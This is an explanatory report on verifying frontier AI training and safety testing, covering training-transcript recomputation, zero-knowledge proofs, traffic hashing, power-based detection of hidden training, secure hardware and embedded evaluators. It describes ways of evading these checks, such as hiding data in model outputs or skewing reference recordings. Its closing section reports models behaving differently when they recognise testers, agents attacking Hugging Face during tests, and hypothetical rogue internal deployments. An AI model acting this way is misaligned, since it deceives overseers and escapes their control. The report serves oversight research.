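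The verifier repeats this for other randomly chosen segments. If 1% of segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding one (1 − 0.99^300). In this example, however, 300 checks would repeat 30% of the run, and Shavit expects companies to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. With a checkpoint at every step, 300 checks would repeat only 0.3% of the run, but the company would have to store far more data. One copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). Saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would therefore take 81 petabytes, compared with 0.8 petabytes for saving one every hundred steps.

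Random checks are likely to miss a short training stage. The late stage of Tülu 405B discussed earlier used about one 80,000th as much computing as the original training, so 300 checks spread evenly over all the computing would have less than a 0.5% chance of landing on it. A verifier should repeat such short stages in full, which takes little computing. A company couldn't easily leave the stage out of its transcript, because the last checkpoint would then differ from the finished model.

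Shavit also estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine. If a company owns 100,000 H100s and each records a hash about every ten days, inspecting 60 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10^26 operations within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, at about 3 × 10^23 operations, inspectors would have to examine 24,300 chips a year, because a small run leaves traces on far fewer chips. These figures assume that the firmware can recognise training. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish it from training, so some chips would have to be exempt.

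### Results that don't repeat exactly

The check needs a tolerance because repeating the same training steps often gives slightly different numbers. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on which part finishes first, and the differences grow over many training steps.

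A tolerance wide enough to allow for honest differences also leaves some room for cheating, and researchers have already fooled an early version of the comparison. The alternative is to make the chips add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slows training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) on eight H100s. The slowdown may be greater for larger runs. One common way of splitting a model across the chips in a machine loses 64% to 89% of its communication speed under the existing fixed-order settings, and the team proposes writing new software to avoid this loss.

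Exact repetition is easier for inference than for training. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted for criticism, Cankaya (2026) points out that popular inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the inference code for its V4 model fully repeatable. One reader agreed but replied that training is much harder, because every component has to be repeatable at once, from the mathematical libraries to the system that feeds in the data, and any software update can break that repeatability. Cankaya's answer is to start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. This is sensible but leaves claims about the training run itself unchecked for now.

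### Forged transcripts

A company might also try to forge the whole transcript. Shavit borrowed the idea of comparing checkpoints from research on proving who trained a model. In that research, the forger is an outsider who has only the finished weights and an unordered dataset. A company that broke a rule would have the real transcript to work from, and might be willing to spend more on a convincing fake than it spent on the run.

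Shavit suggests several defences against forgery. If every run has to start from random weights generated from a short seed, a company can't present one long run as a series of short ones. If the company commits to its data before it knows when the chips will record their hashes, it can't work backwards from a hash to a false account that fits it. Verifiers can also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. These defences don't prove that forgery is impossible. It also isn't clear how a company could commit to its data in advance for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its own training data.

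### A computer both sides trust

The check takes place on an isolated computer because the transcript is full of trade secrets. A company and a domestic auditor could plausibly agree on a third party to run that computer. Rival governments would find it much harder to agree, because either might suspect the other of tampering with the chips during manufacture. Recomputing AI training takes some of the most complicated chips made. Cankaya's system overview notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

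Researchers have proposed two ways to verify a training run without a jointly trusted computer. One relies on mathematics instead, and the other uses several computers that check one another.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the private numbers behind it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the main steps in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The company first commits to its weights and data. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck method lets a verifier confirm a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the company replies with a small formula that must be consistent with its previous reply. A company that started from a false total would almost certainly be caught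 in a contradiction.

The verifier can check the proof on its own computer in seconds or less, so it doesn't need a shared computer. The proof keeps the weights and data secret, although most existing systems still reveal the model's architecture. The proofs don't solve the rounding problem, because existing systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and so prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

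They also make the problem of computing overhead worse. In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. By November 2026, the best figure that Xia and colleagues give for updating a large language model is about 1,000 times. That figure comes from VeriLoRA, a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The comparison favors VeriLoRA because this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on and leaves the rest of the weights fixed.

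Even if a proof took only 1,000 times as much computation as the training itself, proving a whole frontier run would be infeasible. Proving the earlier 10^26-operation run in the same 29 days would take 100 million chips, about five times the number of frontier chips Epoch AI counts in the world.

Proofs of inference are much closer to practical use. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed about 0.39 seconds per token to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a text. In 2026, the company Attestable reported 0.019 seconds per token for a 31-billion-parameter model, on a newer chip and under different conditions. Whether a false proof might pass matters more to a verifier than speed, but outsiders couldn't check this for Attestable's proofs. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company hadn't disclosed which proof system it used as of 12 August.

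Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose reducing the computation needed for proofs of training by proving only random samples. Before training, the company would commit to a description of its method, its data and its starting weights. During training, the chips would hash several intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step, and an outside device would hash the messages between machines. When the auditor picks a step, the company would repeat it on its own chips and feed the numbers into a public proof program. The program would check that the numbers match the hashes and that randomly selected entries in the results follow from the inputs. If it checks 4,605 entries, the probability of missing an error that affects 1% of all entries is about 10^−20.

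The scheme would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to add numbers in a fixed order. The proof program would check the rounded arithmetic that the chips actually perform, and it would keep the architecture secret. It could also keep a running count of operations, so that a company that had committed to a limit couldn't produce a valid proof after exceeding it.

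Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around the middle of 2029, and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust each weight, was done correctly. They say nobody has done this even for a model with a million parameters; presumably they don't count VeriLoRA because it uses whole-number arithmetic and adjusts only an add-on to the model. The design leaves out training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Frontier companies rely heavily on the last two, so even a successful prototype would cover only part of what they do.

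*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a claim about the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training run. The company commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the company proves what score those weights achieve. Because the commitment comes first, the company can't tune the model to the questions. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, and this time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. The proof can support a claim about what a model can do, but not about how much computing or which data went into it, because the proof doesn't cover training.

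### Recording a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, ICML, 2026) proposes another approach, which is to put a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, while the company stores the traffic itself. Months later, the verifier could pick a hash, and the company would have to produce the matching traffic and show in an isolated facility that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

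The design lets each side watch the other's equipment. Fibre-optic splitters copy the light in the cable, so the company can see that the device sends the verifier only hashes. The verifier worries that the company will hide messages in technical details, such as the timing of each data packet. The device therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites other adjustable details with random numbers that both sides generate together.

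Hashes can also reveal secrets if each one covers too little text. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and compare the results with the company's hashes to read its output. Hashing longer stretches of text prevents this.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in Python but haven't built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They expect dedicated hardware to reach that speed, because engineers have already built similar devices that clean up traffic that fast. They also estimate that, with 100,000 chips serving customers at full capacity, the company would have to store at most about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The disks would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

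The most worrying estimate is for messages hidden in a model's answers. If the verifier can't repeat an answer exactly, it has to tolerate small differences, and the company can use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The main remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable, so the whole scheme depends on solving the rounding problem.

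The design suits inference much better than training. A device at the edge of the data centre could monitor data going in and finished weights coming out, but not the enormous exchanges between chips during the run. It is also meant to keep the results of hidden computing from leaving and doesn't directly stop the computing itself, so a company could still train a secret model, use it inside the building and send out a few short conclusions.

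### The isolated facility

Cankaya's system overview places the recomputation in at least three small clusters inside the company's data centre, with parts from different suppliers and no outside connection except a tightly controlled link. The company, the verifier and a third party would each trust a different cluster. The company would supply the traffic behind the hashes that the verifier picked, and each cluster would repeat the work. A verdict would leave the facility only if all the clusters agreed, so each side would need to trust only its own cluster. Guards and cameras would prevent tampering with the equipment.

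The fast chips in these clusters don't have to be trustworthy either. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs but not the result the company claimed, then compares their output with that result. A compromised chip couldn't fake a match because it wouldn't have the claimed result to copy.

The overview still assumes that the verifier already knows about every data centre, which brings back the problem of counting chips. It also assumes that the company has no other way to communicate with its machines, including through radio signals and power lines, and that its declared work explains almost everything that leaves the building. However, the draft leaves open what traffic actually enters and leaves an AI data centre. To cover training, inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or sample the very fast connections inside it. Runs that span several data centres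 would be even harder to cover.

Both sides must also be able to tell cheating from a malfunction. A reader of the draft argued that a company could keep its violations small enough to look like routine errors, and continue until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya had already listed this as an open problem, and it would arise in any system that sometimes raises false alarms.

Much of this apparatus exists because the draft assumes two hostile states with the best hackers in the world. A domestic auditor could probably do without most of it, but would still need repeatable training and a transcript that is hard to forge.

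### What a checked transcript can establish

If the checks work, they can confirm how much computing a run used, because the auditor can multiply the number of steps by the operations in each. They can also reveal properties of the data, such as whether the model learned from code for breaking into computers, and of the method, such as what share of the steps used reinforcement learning. Rules can combine these properties. Shavit gives the example of a rule that forbids a model from exceeding a certain score on a test if it has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on programming.

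A transcript can't show why a company trained a model. A model that is good at finding flaws in software has much the same training history whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A transcript also can't show what happens to the model afterwards, because anyone who holds the weights can copy them without being detected and run them on chips that no verifier watches. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during tests, so a perfect record of their training would not have revealed the attack.

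Even a true transcript covers only one run. To conclude that a company did no other training, the verifier also needs the chip inspections and the ledger.

### Pilots and readiness

Current pilots are small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a trial system that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses DiFR, a method that checks a model's outputs when exact repetition isn't possible, so the trial tests inference and not training. The startup Lucid Computing runs a site with racks of H100 servers for testing verification methods against attack. A rack holds a few dozen chips, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

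More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss these methods. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by one of the organisers, it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running, while evidence about training is a direction for future research. The summary adds that many of the approaches aren't ready for use at scale.

Before any of this is ready, companies could publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs and help one another check them with simple tests, as Shavit suggested in 2023. This wouldn't reveal undisclosed runs, but it would cost little and need no new chips. It would also preserve evidence, because a company that starts publishing hashes in 2029 can't backdate them for models it trained in 2026.

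## Can sensors and chips reveal what work is being done?

Recomputation starts with files that the company hands over. Chips also leave evidence outside those files, because a working chip draws current, fills its memory and exchanges data with other chips. These patterns differ between training and inference, so an auditor with the right sensors might be able to tell the two apart without seeing any code.

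### Why the traces differ

A training step has three phases. The forward pass runs the model on a batch of data, the backward pass works out how to adjust each weight, and the optimiser update makes the adjustments. Inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update is the phase that most clearly reveals training. Memory speed probably limits this phase, so the chip's arithmetic units have less to do and the current dips briefly. Training also uses several times as much memory as running the same model, because it has to store adjustments and intermediate results.

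Training a model and answering users differ even more in how much data they send. Chips that train one model together have to combine their adjustments to its weights, usually after every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, a full set is about as large as the weights, or roughly 810 gigabytes. A 1,000-token answer is a few kilobytes.

The exchange also shows up in the power supply. The chips do little arithmetic while they wait for one another, so power falls by about 30%, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Power rises again when the next step starts, roughly once a second. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

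### Readings that chips already report

The easiest evidence to collect is telemetry, the readings that chips already report about themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings available on every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and the data passing between the chip and the rest of the computer. Software can collect them once a second without measurably slowing the chip, and they don't expose code, weights or training data. A more detailed monitoring method increases running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

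According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the telemetry classifier was 98.2% accurate on average, but its detection rate fell to 42.6% against the hardest disguise. The main problem is that the readings pass through software the company controls, which a better classifier wouldn't solve. The company could replay readings from a customer-service job while the chip trains a model. Telemetry is therefore ready to use where the auditor already trusts the company's software, but it is weak evidence elsewhere.

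### Measuring the current from outside

An auditor can avoid that software by clamping a probe around the chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with one Nvidia H200, taking ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on.

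They then disguised the training in several ways. A classifier trained on the other disguises still caught most new ones at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip during the optimiser update raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Classifiers like this learn from examples of prohibited work, so they may miss a disguise nobody anticipated. Scher and Thiergart described an alternative in which the verifier records permitted work on the company's chips and later flags anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* and knew of no earlier trial using sensors outside the chip.

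### The Kimpson experiment

The experiment used one H200 chip and a language model with 168 million parameters. A Rogowski coil, which senses the magnetic field around a cable, measured the current in the chip's auxiliary supply about 200,000 times a second. Kimpson recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip idled, ran the model, trained it or did other computing.

Kimpson fitted a detector, an isolation forest, only to permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating text). This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random. A five-second window that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest is unusual and gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a separate recording of permitted work.

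Although the detector was fitted on data that contained no training workloads, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways.

Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor on recordings from a single test day. A new window started every second, and an alarm went off when three of five successive windows were over the threshold. The recordings of inference contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the monitor detected all of them. The median delay was 3.0 seconds for the 141 episodes that set off a new alarm. An alarm was already on when the other 47 began. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

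An alarm means only that the chip did something the company hadn't declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI computing, and it flagged a run that discarded every adjustment and so trained nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

### How a bad reference can fail silently

The detector's accuracy is limited by the quality of the reference recordings used to fit it and set its threshold. The verifier has to make these recordings on the company's own chips, while the company controls what those chips run.

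Some mistakes would be obvious to any verifier. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

A partial omission was much worse, and it could happen without anyone cheating. Kimpson fitted the detector only to text generation but included idling in the recording that set the threshold. The detector therefore scored idling as highly unusual, which pushed the threshold above the scores of the hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would have seen the same results as from an honest company.

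A dishonest company could get the same result by running training during the recording. Training in the part used to fit the detector would be treated as normal, and training in the part used to set the threshold would raise the threshold. The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows in that second part exceed, so training needs to make up only about 5% of them to raise the threshold into the range of training scores.

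Running known training from time to time would test whether the alarm works. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so one such test would have exposed the fault. But a slightly raised threshold can let disguised training through while still catching ordinary training, so the tests have to resemble what a cheat would do. Kimpson also wants inspectors to witness the reference recordings, which should be spread over several days. In a rougher check, a reference from a few minutes of one day flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days.

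### From one chip to a data centre

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds good for one chip. At a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips, the same rate would produce

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,136 false alarms an hour,

or about one every three seconds. Even this figure rests mostly on idle chips. The monitor watched 8.35 hours of idling, during which the one false alarm occurred, and less than half an hour of text generation. With so little data, the true rate during text generation could be anything up to about 6.3 alarms an hour for each chip, or 63,000 an hour for the site. The test day included no prompt reading.

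If inspectors at a site with 10,000 chips could investigate one false alarm a day, each chip could raise only one about every 27 years on average. Together the chips would run for 240,000 chip-hours a day, so three days without a false alarm would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the site met this target. The verifier would have to know that the chips did only permitted work during those days.

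Pooling the signals could reduce false alarms. A large training run would set off alarms on many neighbouring chips at once, while unrelated false alarms would be scattered. If the 10,000 chips sit in servers of eight, inspectors could respond only when two chips in the same server start an alarm within the same ten seconds. Assuming false alarms are independent, this would cut their rate from 1,136 an hour to about 1.2 an hour. Requiring three chips would cut it to about one every 53 days.

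False alarms probably wouldn't be independent, however. Chips in one server often run the same model, so a software update or a sudden change in customer traffic could trigger alarms on all eight at once. Nobody has tested a probe on several chips together. A frontier company also serves many models under varied loads, and would have to declare and record each kind of work. The disguises in Kimpson's experiment weren't tuned to beat this detector.

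The most extreme form of pooling is a single meter for a whole building. Chips that train together speed up and slow down together, so their shared rhythm grows in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips, the rhythm is 10,000 times as strong as on one chip, but the fluctuations are only about 100 times as strong.

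Kimpson and colleagues tested such a meter on simulated data. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they used a sonar method for tracking a tone whose frequency changes. With at least two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three a day. Combining a whole day's evidence cut this to roughly one false alarm in 1,000 days, and the method still detected 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In a small real training run, that disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

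If this works in a real building, one meter would replace 10,000 probes and remove most of the false alarms. But some customer-facing work also repeats in a regular cycle and could trigger the detector. Equipment that evens out a data centre's power demand to help the electricity grid could hide training's regular cycle, in which case the verifier would need a meter closer to the chips. The threshold would also have to come from periods known to be free of training, so the verifier would again need a trustworthy reference.

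### How much computing took place

Under most pacing proposals, a company could still do some training. Dean and Larsen's suggested cap, for instance, leaves 15% of compute for capabilities research. An alarm that only detects whether training is happening would then be on all the time, so the verifier would need to know how much training took place.

A meter measures energy, and the energy needed for one operation varies. It depends on the numerical precision, the chip's voltage and even the numbers being multiplied. If the declared work could honestly have used anywhere between 60 and 100 units of energy, a company could do it for 60 and spend the other 40 on something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, turn this into a limit on hidden operations:

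hidden operations ≤ (*D* × *r* + *o*) ÷ *c*

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, *r* is the gap between the highest and lowest energy each could have used, *o* is the uncertainty about energy used for other purposes, such as cooling, and *c* is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Researchers using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips found that, in the worst case, a verifier with a meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work could use a lower precision, at which the chip is faster. The 116% is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the most favourable conditions for the verifier, which include re-running the declared work.

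If the same 5.9% share applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden part could complete a 10^26-operation run in about 196 days. A power meter can therefore support recomputation but can't replace it.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is a chip's signed report of what it is running. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature. It can then sign a report that a verifier checks remotely. Nvidia's H100 already has these features, as well as a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed mode that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. In principle, a company could use the chip to prove that a run stayed below a limit on operations without revealing the weights.

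The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and be confident that nobody has extracted a key. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that Nvidia designed these protections for cloud customers who share machines, and that they don't protect a chip from physical attack by its owner. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, an older secure mode on Intel processors. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips, but in April 2026 Ansari described the secure mode on AI chips as limited to one chip at a time, although Nvidia had said a later generation would cover several.

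A signed report also covers only the chip that signed it, so attestation still depends on a complete count of the chips.

### Guarantee processors in sealed enclosures

The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, would add a second processor, called the "guarantee processor", to monitor the AI chip. Both would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure, and everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor. This processor could count operations, save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

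The company and the verifier would both have to trust the guarantee processor, so its designers recommend open-source designs that anyone can examine. An inspector would still have to confirm that the factory built the published design.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. According to Ansari, nobody had built FlexHEG or tested it against physical attack by April 2026. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

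Mechanisms built into new chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, followed by another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work started in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari fears that by then a few allied countries may no longer dominate chip manufacturing and could find it harder to impose the design on everyone. The pessimistic estimate for when they lose that dominance is about 2032, and the optimistic one is about 2036.

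### Limits on the links between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical by restricting communication between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips connected by fast links, with only a very slow link to everything else. The group can still process customers' requests, because text requires little data, but it can't easily exchange training adjustments with other groups.

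Suppose the outside link carries one gigabyte a second. If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, their combined text takes up about a megabyte a second, or a thousandth of the link's capacity. But training normally requires exchanging a full set of adjustments after every step, and a set for Llama 3.1 405B would take 13.5 minutes to send.

The verifier would have to trust whoever installs and inspects the cables and switches, but wouldn't need access to the company's code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, which could identify the chips in a cluster and limit how many can join it.

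The main weakness of these limits is that researchers are learning to train models with much less communication. Ansari cites the INTELLECT-1 run, whose computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which is long enough for the 13.5-minute transfer above. Companies have used such methods for models with up to 10 billion parameters, but it isn't clear whether the methods work for frontier models. The limits would also allow a group of chips to generate text that later becomes training data, so an auditor would still need to know where the text went.

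### What is ready now

Ansari classifies 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims and seven enforce rules. Some appear at more than one readiness level because a simple version is ready but a more secure one isn't.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' records; physical inspection; coarse power monitoring; telling training from other work when the operator cooperates; export controls |
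| Near term | Telling training from other work when the operator cheats; software checks of chip location; chip registries; attestation with commercial hardware; limits on a cluster's outside connections |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; attestation that withstands a hostile state; proofs of training; FlexHEG; hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Bandwidth limits built into chips; training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

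Everything in the first row and most of the second works with existing chips. Built-in operation counters and off-switches need new chips, but it might be possible to add FlexHEG to existing ones. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not on tests or a survey of experts. In April, Ansari noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The Kimpson experiment and the building-meter simulation have since provided some, but neither used data from a working data centre.

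Ansari observes that the mechanisms an international treaty needs most are the least mature. A treaty would also face stronger attacks, since a state could dissect chips in a laboratory or plant a flaw at the factory, whereas a company trying to avoid a reporting rule would mostly attack software. Ansari argues that even against a state, hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find.

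### Cost, privacy and remote control

Current probes need physical access to every monitored chip and probably a permanent presence on site. The simplest alternative is to meter the whole building, where a few readings a second are enough. New circuits might not add much to a chip. One design for off-switches would place 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, using about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the number on an H100. But Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against attack, and nobody has published how much FlexHEG would slow a chip by handling all its traffic.

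The privacy objection is stronger, because a sensor that can detect training may also reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. Companies worry about exposing trade secrets, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance.

Verifiers can reduce the risk by measuring less. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, and a building meter records far less detail. A probe could also analyse the current on the spot and send out only alarms, but inspectors would then have less evidence for investigating them.

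Remote control raises the most serious political objection. Under some proposals, chips would slow down or stop unless they renewed a digital licence, so whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Ansari expects many states to reject this, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

One reply is to divide the authority, for example by requiring a majority of governments to approve a decision, but no one has worked out such a system in detail. Another is to leave out the off-switch and use attestation and power meters only to report violations, since a domestic regulator can enforce the rules through inspectors and courts. O'Gara and colleagues add that reliable reporting could reduce the need for wider export controls, giving chip makers more customers and buyers a reason to accept monitoring.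 They concede that governments would need to be extremely confident in the reports before relaxing existing controls.

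## How can outsiders confirm that safety tests were done properly?

An outsider could have used a ledger or a power meter to confirm that OpenAI was running tests in July 2026, but not to judge whether the tests were any good. Someone has to examine the tests, the model and what the company does with the results. Until recently, companies mostly let outside researchers test a finished model shortly before its release, and such testing leaves out much of what an outsider would want to know.

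### Why testing a finished model is weak evidence

A company's own staff often start using a model long before the public can. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that some of the most severe risks may arise in this period. It gives the example of a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, which might set itself running inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. A test just before release would come too late to prevent either, as it would have for the Hugging Face incident.

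Safety also depends on the company's procedures. The same model is less dangerous if the company monitors every use and its staff act on warnings than if the monitoring has gaps. A tester who receives only the model can't find those gaps.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported in August 2026. The researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the models seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but with employees of AI companies the models gave more cautious answers, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt,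 who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. An evaluator probably needs records of ordinary use, which only the company has, to see how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. The evaluator probably also needs artificial tests for situations that haven't come up yet.

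Tests before release can still produce strong evidence of danger. If a model breaks into a computer system during a test, it clearly has the ability to do so. A test that finds no danger is much harder to interpret, because the model may have held back or the testers may have missed the prompt that would have revealed the ability.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR, the institute that investigated the Hugging Face incident, tried a broader approach earlier in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the companies themselves instead of a single model, and examines whether AI agents inside them could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the question into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether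 they could get past the safeguards). It plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed.

A laboratory can go further by embedding evaluators with employee-like access. Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. Both companies have since signed agreements, which are also relevant to their pledge under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to use outside auditors or evaluators.

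Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and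 narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI divided the work by subject among four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their own terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what OpenAI has published about METR and Goodfire.

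| Evaluator and company | Team and duration | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Models, safety practices and incidents | No veto; redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report; redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
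| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; its monitors | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce's staff will examine at least one internal-only model, including its raw reasoning, but can publish only what they learn about released models. This restriction is particularly awkward because an outside check would add the most for internal-only models. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will see all of it. Transluce can also raise disputes about access with that committee, and says it will publicly list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

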